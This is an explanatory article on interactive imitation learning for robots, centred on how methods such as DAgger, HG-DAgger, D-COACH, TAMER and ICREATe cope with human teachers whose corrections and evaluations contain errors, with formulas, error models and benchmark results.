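# Learning from human teachers who make mistakes: interactive imitation learning and how its robustness is tested

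## How a machine learns from a teacher who watches and corrects it

Interactive imitation learning is a family of methods for training a robot or software agent (the learner) while a person (the teacher) watches it act and gives feedback. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, a survey by Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022), describes it as a branch of imitation learning in which people give feedback intermittently while the robot acts, so that its behaviour improves as it works. Ordinary imitation learning records a set of demonstrations first and trains on them afterwards.

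In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) tested their training system on eight tasks, one of which was teaching a robot arm to hang a mug on a rack. The operator sits at a small motorised replica of the arm, which moves in step with the robot. When the mug is about to miss the rack, the operator grips the replica to take control, guides the handle into place, and lets go to hand control back. The system records the robot's observations and the operator's commands, and after 25 attempts it retrains the robot on all the demonstrations and corrections so far. The arm hung the mug in 6 of 25 trials before any corrections and in 23 of 25 after four rounds.

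If the operator misjudges the distance and steers the handle to the wrong side of the rack, the software stores those frames too. It labels them as a human takeover and trains on them along with the rest, but it doesn't record whether the takeover was good or bad. The retrained arm will therefore tend to repeat the operator's mistake. It will do so in the same situation where it needed help, because that is where the operator stepped in and where other data are likely to be scarce.

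### The training loop

A state is the learner's situation at one moment, as far as its sensors report it, and an action is the command it issues next. For one self-driving car discussed below, the state was seven numbers (position on the road, heading, speed, distances to the lane edges and to the nearest obstacle in each lane) and the action was a steering angle and a speed. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, written π(a|s), the probability of choosing action a in state s.

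Training then runs in a loop. The learner observes the state and acts on its current policy while the teacher watches. If the teacher intervenes, the software stores the state together with the feedback. The software updates the policy on the stored data, either after each intervention or after a batch of attempts.

Each method needs a rule for interpreting the teacher's silence. Some methods ignore it because the teacher may have stopped paying attention. In *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues, 2022), the robot arm instead treats every uncorrected step as approved unless the teacher presses a button to say otherwise. If the teacher looks away for ten seconds, whatever the robot does in that time is therefore recorded as approved.

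### Why the learner's own states matter

An alternative to learning from a teacher's corrections is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action from a fixed set of recordings. These recordings contain only the states the expert visited, so recordings of a good driver, for example, rarely show the car at the edge of the road. A small error can take the learner into a state no demonstration covers, where its next action is likely to be worse.

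Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if a policy errs with probability ε on the states the expert visits, the extra mistakes it makes over a task of T steps can grow as T²ε instead of the hoped-for Tε. They cite an example in which a program predicts a sequence and each prediction depends on the previous one. With a 1% error rate in training and a sequence of 100 steps, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes, compared with one if the errors did not compound.

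Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The first policy trains on the expert's own runs. After that the learner drives, the expert labels every state the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken, and the next policy trains on all the data collected so far. (The expert may also take the controls on a random fraction of the steps, usually a shrinking one.) The training set comes to contain the states that the learner's own errors produce, together with the way back from them. With enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies π satisfies

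J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε + O(1)

Here J is the total cost of a run, π\* is the expert's policy, and ε is now the error of the best available policy on the states the learners visited. The most that one wrong action can add to the cost, if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, is u. When mistakes are recoverable, u stays small and the cost grows in proportion to T.

The two terms that matter on the right-hand side are J(π\*), the expert's own cost, and ε, which measures disagreement with the expert's labels. The theorem therefore guarantees that the learner will end up close to its teacher, which is useful only if the teacher is good.

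DAgger also suits human teachers poorly. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (Welte and Rayyes, 2025) notes that the expert in DAgger was usually another algorithm, because labelling every sample is too much work for a person. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that the procedure also spoils the labels, so that even a competent driver can become a bad teacher. A person who turns a steering wheel and sees the car do something else gets no useful feedback on their own steering. If control switches at random between person and machine, the person feels a lag in the controls and starts to overcorrect.

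In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the teacher decides when to intervene. The learner acts until the teacher sees it heading for trouble, and the teacher then takes sole control until the learner is safe again. Only the teacher's actions during these takeovers are added to the training set. Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road, starting every method from the same 10,000 expert labels. In simulation, ordinary DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the learner took more of the control, and they suspect this happened because the human labels got worse. On the real car, with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while behavioural cloning had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues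 warn that these numbers are very small, and that the method does not suit tasks where the person cannot spot danger and react quickly.

### Where people correct robots now

HG-DAgger still works well. In 2026, Ai and colleagues, whose mug-hanging arm opened this section, used it as the training rule for three kinds of robot. After 100 corrected runs per task, average success over the eight tasks rose from 25.6% to 93.9%, compared with 58.3% when the same robots got 100 extra demonstrations instead. Operators spent 72% less time in control per attempt in the last round than in the first.

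In another test, the system was trained on all the data, including the learner's own uncorrected actions. This lowered the success rate only from 90% to 88% on one simulated task, but from 92.8% to 10.8% on the other. Bad training data can evidently do a great deal of harm, even when it comes from the learner itself. In both tasks, a person chose when to intervene, but a motion-planning program produced the corrective movements, so we can learn little from this comparison about clumsy corrections by human hands.

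Much of the other recent work concerns vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motion. *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes one that folds clothes and improves through takeovers modelled on HG-DAgger. According to *HIL-UMI* (2026), the robotics company Physical Intelligence trains its π\*0.6 model on demonstrations, the robot's own experience and corrections by remote control. In *RoboPrompt* (2026), people give only sparse steering hints. On three real tasks, including inserting bread and hanging a cup, each round of retraining raised success and reduced the steering needed in the next round.

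Some of these systems have features that make sense only because teachers are imperfect. People notice trouble late, so *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) lets the operator of a dexterous hand send the robot back to any point in the previous five seconds and start the correction before the error has grown. Corrections are also scarce. *FlowDAgger* (2026) leaves the large policy frozen and trains a small network in front of it. According to the paper, training this network on corrections alone would overfit it to a handful of states. With so few examples, one wrong correction is a noticeable share of the data the robot has about a situation.

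*SteerUMI* (2026) collects corrections with handheld devices, which avoids the cost of running a physical robot. *Training in Deployment* (2026) instead uses a working robot, with a person taking over when needed. It organises the training data by whether the person or the policy produced each action, which is a sensible proxy for quality as long as the person usually acts better than the policy.

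### Corrections and evaluations

All the takeovers described so far are absolute corrections, in which the teacher shows the action that the learner should have taken. These corrections carry the most information but are the hardest for the teacher to give, because the teacher must be able to do the task through the robot's controls. Someone who is good at the task may not be able to do that. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) cites a user study of assembly work that found almost no correlation between how well people assembled parts by hand and how well they did it by guiding a robot arm.

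A relative correction asks for less. The teacher indicates only the direction in which the action should change: more to the left, say, or slower. The representative method is D-COACH, which Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, introduced. For each dimension of the action the teacher sends a signal h of −1, 0 or 1. The software multiplies it by a fixed step size e, adds the result to the action the learner took, and trains the policy on the sum as though the teacher had demonstrated it:

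label = a + h·e

If the steering is at −0.3, the step size is 1 and the teacher presses "right", the label is 0.7, though the correct value may have been 0.1. A relative correction can therefore be in the right direction and still produce a bad label. This is one reason later work, such as *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025), treats a correction as a range of acceptable actions. D-COACH also stores its labels in a memory and trains on them repeatedly, which speeds up learning a good deal but also repeats training on wrong labels.

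Evaluative feedback requires even less of the teacher, who only judges whether an action was good or bad and need not know the right one. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presents TAMER, a framework in which the learner builds a model that predicts how much the teacher would approve of each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest prediction. When the teacher gives a signal, the software compares it with the prediction and uses the difference to adjust the model. When the teacher gives no signal, the model stays the same. The learner does not add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assume that the teacher has already considered the long-term consequences. An inverted evaluation (praise for a bad action, or disapproval of a good one) can change which actions the teacher gets to judge later. If the teacher disapproves of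 a good action, the learner may stop choosing it, and the teacher then has no chance to correct the mistake until the predictions for the alternatives have fallen too.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people's approval of an action depends on the learner's earlier behaviour, so it can't be treated as a fixed property of the action. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal by rating its actions from −50 to 50. In the third run, every worker saw the dog take the same safe but roundabout route. Workers who had earlier seen it behave badly gave the first step of that run an average of +9.8, while those who had seen it behave well gave the same step −10.8. Both groups were judging improvement, so neither was mistaken. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore treat feedback as a measure of how much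 better an action is than the learner's current behaviour, and use it directly to make the action more or less probable.

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, extended this to neural networks under the name Deep COACH. Their agents learned simple tasks in the video game Minecraft, from raw pixels, with 10 to 15 minutes of human feedback. The teacher's signal is again −1, 0 or 1, and its sign decides whether the update pushes the policy towards the action or away from it, so an inverted evaluation pushes the policy the wrong way. Because people take time to react, Deep COACH credits each signal to the action one step earlier, just over a second before. If a teacher reacts faster or slower than that, a correct judgement can be credited to the wrong action.

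Two unrelated methods are called COACH. MacGlashan's COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans") learns from evaluations, while Celemin's COACH ("COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans"), the basis of D-COACH, learns from relative corrections. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues also spell out D-COACH as "Deep COACH". Below, D-COACH always means the method that learns from corrections, and Deep COACH means the one that learns from evaluations.

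### The loss that copies the teacher

Once a correction has become a pair of a state s and an action a, most methods train on it in the same way. They adjust the policy to minimise

L = −log π(a|s)

The loss is small when the policy gives the teacher's action a high probability and large when it does not, whether or not that action was right. If in some state a teacher names the right action six times and a wrong one four times, the loss is lowest when the policy chooses the wrong action 40% of the time.

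For continuous actions, the usual choice is a bell curve of fixed width centred on the network's output. Chisari and colleagues note that minimising this loss then amounts to minimising the squared distance to the teacher's action, so the best output is the average of the labels. Averaging works well when errors are small and cancel out, but badly when they are large. For example, if the teacher steers left around an obstacle in half of the labels and right in the other half, the average action drives straight into it.

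Chisari and colleagues multiply the loss for each step by a weight q. Uncorrected steps get a weight of 1, and steps the teacher has rejected get 0. Corrected steps get the current ratio of uncorrected to corrected samples, so that the more numerous uncorrected steps don't outweigh them. With nine uncorrected steps for every corrected one, each correction, right or wrong, counts nine times as much as an uncorrected step.

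Schmittle and colleagues sorted nine earlier methods by whether they model noise in the teacher's feedback. DAgger, MacGlashan's COACH and Deep COACH do not model it. Schmittle and colleagues call DAgger very effective when the teacher's action labels are noiseless.

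## The kinds of teacher error and what an error rate means

To allow for a teacher's errors, the designer of a learning method has to make assumptions about them. The table below lists the kinds of error that recur in the literature. In it, a\* is the right action, a is the action the learner took, K is the number of actions to choose from, and η is the error rate, the share of the teacher's feedback that is wrong.

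| Error | What the learner receives | An everyday cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random wrong action | a\* with probability 1 − η; each other action with probability η/(K − 1) | The teacher doesn't know and guesses |
| Confused pair | a\* with probability 1 − η; one particular lookalike with probability η | Mixing up left and right |
| Inverted evaluation | The true judgement f (1 or −1) with probability 1 − η; −f with probability η | Pressing the wrong button |
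| Gaussian noise | a\* + ω, with ω drawn from a bell curve centred on zero | An unsteady hand |
| Angular error | a + e·h, where h points β degrees away from the right direction | A bad viewing angle |
| Partial correction | The right values for some parts of the action, the learner's own for the rest | One joystick for two arms |
| Late feedback | At time t, a judgement of the action at time t − d | Reaction time |
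| Missing feedback | A signal with probability p, otherwise nothing | Looking away |
| Systematic error | The same wrong action g(s) whenever the state s is of a certain kind | A misunderstood rule |

### Choosing the wrong action

The standard model of teacher error, a random wrong action, comes from research on image classifiers. In *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017) call label noise symmetric if every label has the same chance of being wrong and each incorrect class is equally likely to replace the correct one.

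Yu, Han and Tsang (2024), in *USN*, apply this model to imitation learning. They imagine hiring amateurs to label recorded driving scenes with one of four commands (continue, left, straight or right), and expect the amateurs to guess when a picture is confusing, for example at an intersection. That explanation doesn't fit the formula very well, because such errors would depend on the state, while symmetric noise is as common on an empty straight road as at an intersection.

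Yu and colleagues also use pair flipping, in which mistakes on an action always produce the same similar action, and a form of noise that depends on the state. In the state-dependent version, their program draws a separate error rate for each recorded step from a bell curve around η with a standard deviation of 0.1. If η is 40%, about one step in six has an error rate above 50%. The program then scores the wrong actions by multiplying the state's features by a table of random weights, and picks one according to the scores. Because the weights stay fixed, similar states tend to produce the same wrong action.

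Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, assume that each of a teacher's evaluations flips independently with the same probability. They attribute these errors to limited expertise, mental load and distraction. Software can also flip feedback. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, built a robot car that took its feedback from the teacher's facial expressions, and they point out that misreading an expression turns approval into disapproval.

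If there are only two actions, a wrong correction and an inverted evaluation are equivalent. The only wrong correction is the opposite of the right action, and "you should have gone left" means the same as "going right was bad". With six actions they differ, because a disapproval, even a correct one, leaves five candidates for the right action.

### Imprecise corrections

A motor command consists of one or more continuous values, so a human correction almost never matches the right action exactly. If every inexact correction counted as wrong, any teacher would have an error rate near 100%. An error rate for continuous actions therefore means little without a threshold for how far a correction can be from the right action before it counts as an error.

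The error rate of the simulated teacher in *From Action Labels to Sets* depends heavily on what counts as an error. The variance of the teacher's noise is a constant, λ, times the squared distance between the learner's action and the right one, so larger corrections are noisier. The paper attributes such noise to fatigue and to the limits of remote-control devices. With λ = 0.5, the error rate is only 8% if an error is a correction that points away from the right action. But noise can also push a correction off to the side. If noise of that size affects each of three dimensions independently, 57% of corrections end up farther from the right action than the learner's own action was, so the error rate is 57% when an error means a correction that is worse than none.

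Relative corrections have a similar boundary. Suppose the learner's action is a distance D from the right one, and the teacher's signal moves it by a step e at an angle β to the right direction. The squared distance afterwards is

D² − 2De·cos β + e²

so the label is an improvement only if e is less than 2D·cos β. At an angle of 45° the step must be shorter than 1.41 times D, and at 90° or more no step helps. A perfectly aimed correction can fail the test as well, if the step is more than twice the distance. That is what happened in the steering example of the previous section, where D was 0.4 and e was 1. *From Action Labels to Sets* keeps its angular errors below 90°, so its simulated teacher is imprecise but never points the wrong way.

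A relative correction can also go out of date. Suppose the correct steering value is 0.1 and the learner steers at −0.3. If the teacher nudges it 0.2 to the right, the label is −0.1. This label is an improvement when the teacher gives it, but once the policy has reached 0.1, training on the stored label pulls it back to the left.

Teachers give partial corrections when their controls can't cover the whole action. In the two-arm lifting task in *From Action Labels to Sets*, the teacher corrects one arm at a time while the other keeps following the policy. A method that copies the whole recorded action then learns the uncorrected arm's movement as though the teacher had demonstrated it.

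### Late and missing feedback

Deep COACH assumes that the teacher's reaction time is fixed, but Arakawa and colleagues simulated a teacher whose feedback arrived immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time. They found that feedback could harm existing learning methods that treated it as immediate.

When a learner ignores the delay in feedback, the error rate depends on how good the learner is, even if the teacher's judgement is perfect. In a rough calculation, such a learner assigns 70% of the signals to the wrong action. If half of its actions are good, in no particular order, half of those misplaced signals still have the right sign, so the effective error rate is 35%. If 90% of its actions are good, the rate falls to about 13%.

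Missing feedback costs the learner data. Where a method counts silence as approval, every mistake the teacher overlooks also becomes an inverted evaluation.

*Symbol Grounding and Task Learning from Imperfect Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2021) tested both omissions and false corrections on a program that builds towers from coloured blocks. A simulated teacher objects when a move breaks a hidden rule, such as that red blocks must stand on blue ones, and the learner takes silence to mean the move was fine. Some moves break a rule directly, but others only make it impossible to finish the tower later, and a person could easily miss those.

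When the teacher missed only the indirect violations, the learner made more mistakes overall, but by the end it was making them at about the same rate as a learner with a perfect teacher. The results were much worse when the teacher missed direct violations and also objected to correct moves. With each of these errors at 25%, a learner that trusted the teacher sometimes failed to learn the task. False corrections therefore seem more harmful than omissions, but the two tests don't isolate their effect, because they also differed in the type of violation.

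### What the percentage counts

Papers do not all mean the same thing by a noise level. A common procedure is to replace a label, with probability p, by one drawn at random from all K options. The draw sometimes lands on the right label by luck, so the true error rate, as *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) sets out, is only

η = (K − 1)p/K

With two options, "40% noise" of this sort means that 20% of the labels are wrong, and with six options it means that 33% are. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) uses this procedure for ratings on a scale. At its noise level of 0.1, 7.5% of the ratings on a four-point scale would be wrong.

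In *USN*, Yu and colleagues call ε the noise rate, but their printed tables for symmetric and pair-flip noise give ε as the probability of keeping the right action. Taken literally, the tables would make 90% of the labels wrong at 10% noise. This is almost certainly a slip, because their procedure for state-dependent noise has the probabilities the right way round, and in their tests a model trained on clean data fits the corrupted labels worse as ε rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

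An error rate also depends on whether it is measured as a share of the feedback given or of all steps. If a teacher corrects one step in ten and 40% of those corrections are wrong, the teacher's error rate is 40% by the first measure and 4% by the second. All error rates below are shares of the feedback given.

### What one label is worth

Even with the definition settled, a 40% error rate is far worse in some tasks than in others. Information theory gives a way to measure the difference. Its unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The average uncertainty about whether a label is right, given an error rate η, is

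H(η) = −η·log₂ η − (1 − η)·log₂(1 − η)

Suppose that before the teacher speaks, each of K actions is equally likely to be the right one. The learner's uncertainty is then log₂ K bits. After the teacher names an action, the learner still doesn't know whether the label is right, which accounts for H(η) bits. If the label is wrong, which happens a fraction η of the time, the right action could be any of the other K − 1. With errors spread evenly, the information in one label is therefore

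I = log₂ K − H(η) − η·log₂(K − 1)

For two actions the last term is zero, because log₂ 1 = 0. The formula becomes 1 − H(η), which *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (2017) gives as the capacity of a binary channel that flips messages at random. At a 40% error rate, H is 0.529 + 0.442 = 0.971, so the capacity is 0.029 bits.

For six actions, log₂ 6 is 2.585 and 0.4 × log₂ 5 is 0.929, so a label contains 2.585 − 0.971 − 0.929 = 0.685, or about 0.69, bits of information. That is more than twenty times as much as a label with two options contains at the same error rate.

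*Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) uses this quantity to estimate how many noisy labels are worth one correct label. At a 40% error rate, one correct label is worth about 34 noisy labels when there are two actions and about four when there are six. These figures are approximate, and too low when all the labels are for a single state. For example, with two actions and the same error rate, the majority of 35 labels is right only about 89% of the time.

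Guan and colleagues also show that a network can learn from labels that are mostly wrong. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, and it misread 1.01% of test images after training on correct labels. When they changed half of the training labels to random wrong digits, it misread 2.29%, and with 80% of the labels wrong, it misread 8.23%. The network could still learn at 80% because the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, so the right label appeared 20% of the time and each wrong one about 9%. By the formula above, such a label contains 0.064 bits, about twice as much as a two-way label with a 40% error rate.

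The amount of information in feedback also depends on its type. Suppose a learner picks one of six actions at random and the teacher says only whether it was good, and is wrong 40% of the time. That evaluation contains about 0.016 bits of information, roughly a fortieth of what a correction provides at the same error rate.

No later processing can recover this loss. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) makes this point for classifiers. Noise removes information from each label before any correction method is applied, so every method starts with the same limited information. A better method can only use more of what remains or get information from another source.

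### Where feedback stops being informative

Feedback contains no information when the probability of each label is the same whatever the right action is. With two labels, this happens at an error rate of 50%. Above 50%, feedback is informative again if the learner accounts for the error rate by reversing the labels, in which case a teacher who is wrong 90% of the time is as useful as one who is right 90% of the time.

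For K actions with evenly spread errors, the right label is as common as each wrong one when 1 − η = η/(K − 1), which gives

η = (K − 1)/K

With K possible actions, the limit is an error rate of (K − 1)/K, which is 83% for six actions and 90% for ten. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a classifier can tolerate symmetric noise, where every wrong label is equally likely, at any error rate below this limit if its losses over all K possible labels always add up to the same constant. The noise then multiplies the difference in average loss between any two classifiers by 1 − ηK/(K − 1), where η is the error rate. This factor is positive below the limit, so the ranking of the classifiers stays the same. At a 40% error rate, it is 0.2 for two actions and 0.52 for six. At the limit it reaches zero, and all classifiers have the same average loss.

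The proof applies to averages over unlimited data, which a robot with a few dozen corrections does not have. The usual imitation loss, −log π(a|s), also lacks the required property.

*Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) explains the limit as a requirement that correct labels stay in the majority. Strictly, they only need to be more common than any single wrong label. With six actions and an 80% error rate, the right action gets 20% of the labels and each wrong one gets 16%, so the right action is still the most common label.

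All of this assumes that errors are spread evenly over the wrong actions. If the teacher instead always confuses the right action with the same similar one, then at a 40% error rate, 60 of every 100 labels are right and the other 40 all name that one wrong action. With six actions and evenly spread errors, each wrong action would get only 8. A learner that picks the most common label can then tolerate only error rates below 50%, however many actions there are. Yet these labels contain more information than labels with evenly spread errors at the same rate, about 1.61 bits each with six actions, because a learner that knew which actions the teacher confuses could narrow the answer down to two, though few learners know this.

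### Outvoting the errors

Independent errors have one great weakness, which is that more labels can outvote them. If the teacher labels the same two-way choice n times (n odd) and each label is wrong with probability η, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k)·(1 − η)ᵏ·ηⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k labels are right. At a 40% error rate, one label is right 60% of the time, the majority of 11 labels is right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98%. With six actions and evenly spread errors, 11 labels are enough for about 97%, because the wrong votes split five ways.

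Li and colleagues argue more generally that a learner with unlimited feedback eventually finds the right policy as long as correct labels outnumber incorrect ones, but teachers run out of patience long before that. At 101 labels per decision, a task with only fifty distinct decisions would need more than 5,000 labels.

In practice a robot rarely visits exactly the same state twice. A neural network treats similar states alike, so the labels on those states act as votes on the right action. Guan and colleagues' network coped with wrong labels in this way. Each digit image had one label, fixed before training, but the network also learned from the labels on thousands of similar images.

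The effect of teacher errors also depends on how the learner chooses its actions. Training with the usual loss makes a policy match the proportions of right and wrong labels. A learner that always takes the most probable action therefore follows the majority label, but one that samples its actions from the learned probabilities repeats the teacher's mistakes at the full error rate, no matter how many labels it has seen.

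For continuous actions, averaging takes the place of voting. If each correction has random noise with variance σ² and a constant bias b, the expected squared error of the average of n corrections is

b² + σ²/n

Four times as many corrections halve the typical random error. The bias stays exactly as it was.

### Errors that repeat

A bias is a simple case of systematic error, an error the teacher repeats in the same kind of situation. The overall error rate doesn't show whether errors are systematic. The next table compares five teachers who are each wrong 40% of the time and shows how often the most common label in a state is right (with ties broken at random).

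| Teacher with a 40% error rate | 1 label | 11 labels | 101 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions, independent errors | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| Six actions, independent errors spread evenly | 60% | 97% | over 99% |
| Six actions, independent errors that all go to one lookalike | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| Always wrong in 40% of states, always right in the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Two actions, wrong 10% of the time in half of the states and 70% in the other half | 60% | 54% | 50% |

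If the teacher is always wrong in certain states, the learner gains no more from a thousand labels there than from one. The teacher in the bottom row is worse, and also more realistic, since people are usually reliable on some parts of a task and confused about others. Each extra label strengthens the majority answer, including the wrong answer in the half of the states that this teacher misunderstands, so collecting more feedback makes the learner less accurate.

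Tests with simulated teachers mostly leave out systematic errors. According to *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022), most methods for learning from human feedback assume that people are noisy but unbiased, a model it calls "of course, wrong". Guan and colleagues report that their network can outdo its teacher "provided the teacher's errors are random".

There is some evidence that different people make the same mistakes. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) drew on earlier experiments in which people learned how a robot behaves and then took tests on it. On the tests selected for the study, most of the people who answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer. The study chose tests for this pattern, so the finding does not show how common such tests are. When teachers share a misconception, a majority vote among more of them will not correct it.

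Scripted teachers can also make unintended systematic errors. The simulated teacher in Arakawa and colleagues' maze approves of any move that reduces the distance to the goal, counted in squares as if there were no walls. Wherever the route has to lead away from the goal to get round a wall, the teacher disapproves of the right move on every visit.

A teacher's habit can do similar damage without being an error. In *Learning from an Imitable Teacher* (2026), a scripted teacher showed a robot how to push a switch, always starting the push 4 cm above it. The robot learned to push 4 cm down instead of pushing until it reached the switch. When it started 10 mm out of place, it ended up 11 mm out of place and failed, although the teacher's pushes had worked. In another task, the teacher held a peg still for 10 to 15 steps before letting go. One network trained on these demonstrations failed all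 240 attempts, typically by holding the peg until time ran out.

In the same project, sensible demonstrations also conflicted with sensible corrections. The gripper went straight down to the object in the demonstrations, but in the corrections it first rose to 2 cm above the grasp. In 48 of its 83 failures, one trained policy hovered 1.5 to 2 cm above the grasp, where the downward and upward motions it had learned cancelled out.

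Errors made during a takeover are neither fully independent nor fully systematic. If an operator steers the wrong way for thirty frames, all thirty labels are wrong because of one misjudgement, so together they provide only as much independent evidence as one label. A test that corrupts each frame separately makes the errors easier to detect, because it gives the learner 29 more independent labels than a real operator would.

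Asking a teacher the same question twice can expose a careless mistake, because the second answer will probably differ from the first. Guan and colleagues report that when medical experts graded the same eye image twice, their two grades agreed only 70.7% of the time. In the other 29.3% of cases, at least one of the grades was wrong. Matching grades may still be wrong, because an expert with a firm misconception gives the same wrong grade both times.

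## Asking the teacher again where the feedback conflicts

Careless mistakes tend to contradict other feedback about the same situation, so a learner can look for contradictions and ask the teacher about them. Celemin and Kober (2023), in *Knowledge- and ambiguity-aware robot learning from corrective and evaluative feedback*, used this idea in a method called ICREATe (Interactive Corrections and Reinforcements for an Epistemic and Aleatoric uncertainty-aware Teaching), which accepts both corrections and evaluations. It alerts the teacher when the learner has little data about its current state or when the feedback about that state is contradictory. The method works only for tasks with a fixed list of actions, such as the buttons of a video game.

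### Turning feedback into votes

ICREATe stores each piece of feedback as a state s, an action a and a verdict h of 1 or −1. When the teacher takes over and demonstrates an action, the robot carries it out, as in HG-DAgger, and ICREATe stores the action with h = 1. When the teacher praises or punishes, ICREATe attaches the verdict to the action from one time step earlier, because the teacher has to see an action's effect before judging it.

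The software then turns each verdict into a row of targets, one for each action. For praise or a correction, the target is 1 for the action in question and 0 for all the others. For a punishment it is the reverse, with 0 for the punished action and 1 for all the others. Training minimises

L = −Σ lᵢ·log π(aᵢ|s), summed over all actions i

where lᵢ is the target for action i. If many pieces of feedback concern the same state, this loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities are proportional to the summed targets, so the feedback works like a vote. Praise or a correction is one vote for one action, and a punishment is one vote for every action except the punished one. Even a teacher who only ever punishes can train the policy, because the action with the fewest punishments ends up with the most votes.

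With more than two actions, wrong evaluations do more damage than wrong corrections. Suppose there are six actions, the learner already takes the right one, and 40% of the feedback is wrong. Ten corrections give the right action six votes on average and each wrong action 0.8. Ten evaluations also give the right action six votes on average, but they give each wrong action four, because each wrong evaluation counts as a vote for all five wrong actions. The right action's lead is therefore smaller with evaluations, and chance can more easily put a wrong action ahead.

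### Two reasons to ask

The policy is a neural network with several output branches, or heads, which share a first layer. All the heads learn the same task, but they differ in size, starting weights and the random batches of data they train on. Training brings their predictions into agreement where there is plenty of data, but in unfamiliar states the predictions tend to scatter. ICREATe takes the action with the highest average probability across the heads, and uses the variance between their predictions as its measure of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from lack of data.

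Another branch of the network, A(s), measures aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from contradictions in the data. After each policy update, the software compares the policy's choices with the stored feedback and marks every clash. A clash occurs if the teacher punished the action the policy now chooses, or demonstrated or praised a different one. A(s) learns to predict the probability of a clash in each state. Celemin and Kober assume that, with enough training, the policy network can fit any consistent set of labels. Any clashes that remain should then come from contradictory feedback. For example, if the teacher demonstrated "left" once and "right" once in the same state, the policy can match only one.

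This assumption can fail in both directions. Early in training, A(s) is high even where the labels are consistent, because the policy has not yet fitted them. Celemin and Kober consider this a useful side effect, since more feedback helps there too. Missing a real contradiction is more troublesome. This can happen when a very flexible network fits two contradictory labels whose states differ slightly, as they nearly always do on a real robot.

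If either measure exceeds its threshold, the software alerts the teacher, who can correct, evaluate or do nothing. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that one such method, ThriftyDAgger, is only as good as its estimates of how unfamiliar a state is and how likely the task is to fail. The robot asks for help when a state is unfamiliar or the task seems likely to fail, and the thresholds control how often it asks.

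### When the teacher doesn't answer

ICREATe sometimes counts silence as approval. Chisari and colleagues' method does this all the time, but ICREATe does it only while an alert is on, because an alerted teacher is probably watching. It also allows for reaction time. Celemin and Kober take a published model of how long people need to respond, a gamma distribution P with shape 2 and scale 0.28 seconds, and solve

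∫ P(t) dt = 0.95, from t = 0 to t = t_g

for the grace period t_g, by which 95% of responses should have come. The answer is about 1.3 seconds. If an alert lasts longer than that and the teacher gives no feedback, the software stores every further step as praised until the teacher intervenes or the alert ends. The teacher can suspend the rule with a signal that means "I'm busy" or "I don't know whether this is right".

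These approvals fall where the policy is most likely to be wrong. If the teacher overlooks the alert, the learner approves its own doubtful choices, which extends the lead of whichever action is ahead. Suppose there are two actions, and the right one leads by six votes to five. Ten steps without a response from the teacher make that 16 to 5, and it would then take twelve wrong labels in a row to put the wrong action ahead. If the wrong action had been leading six to five, it would become just as hard to overtake. At a 40% error rate, the right action leads after 11 labels about 75% of the time, so these approvals would extend the right action's lead about three times as often as the wrong one's.

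### The simulated test

Celemin and Kober tested ICREATe on CartPole, in which the learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced, and on the Atari games Skiing, Pong and Enduro. The learner saw four numbers in CartPole, the console's 128 bytes of memory in Skiing and Pong, and the last four screen images in Enduro. The simulated teacher was a trained expert policy that gave feedback on a fixed share of time steps. Celemin and Kober set this share for each game by measuring how often an expert teacher gave feedback. If a learner asked questions, the teacher gave it less unprompted feedback to compensate.

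In every run, 40% of the teacher's feedback was wrong. A wrong correction named a random other action, and a wrong evaluation was the opposite of the true one. The comparison methods were HG-DAgger, Deep TAMER (a version of TAMER with a deep neural network) and CEILing (Chisari and colleagues' method). The table gives the final returns, or game scores; higher is better. "Both" means that half of the feedback was corrections and half evaluations, except for CEILing, which combines the two in its own way.

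| Method | Feedback | CartPole | Skiing | Pong | Enduro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep TAMER | Evaluations | 24.4 | −11,364 | −16.6 | 25.4 |
| CEILing | Both | 17.85 | −28,180 | −17.65 | 11.4 |
| HG-DAgger | Corrections | 107.6 | −9,540 | 4.8 | 79.3 |
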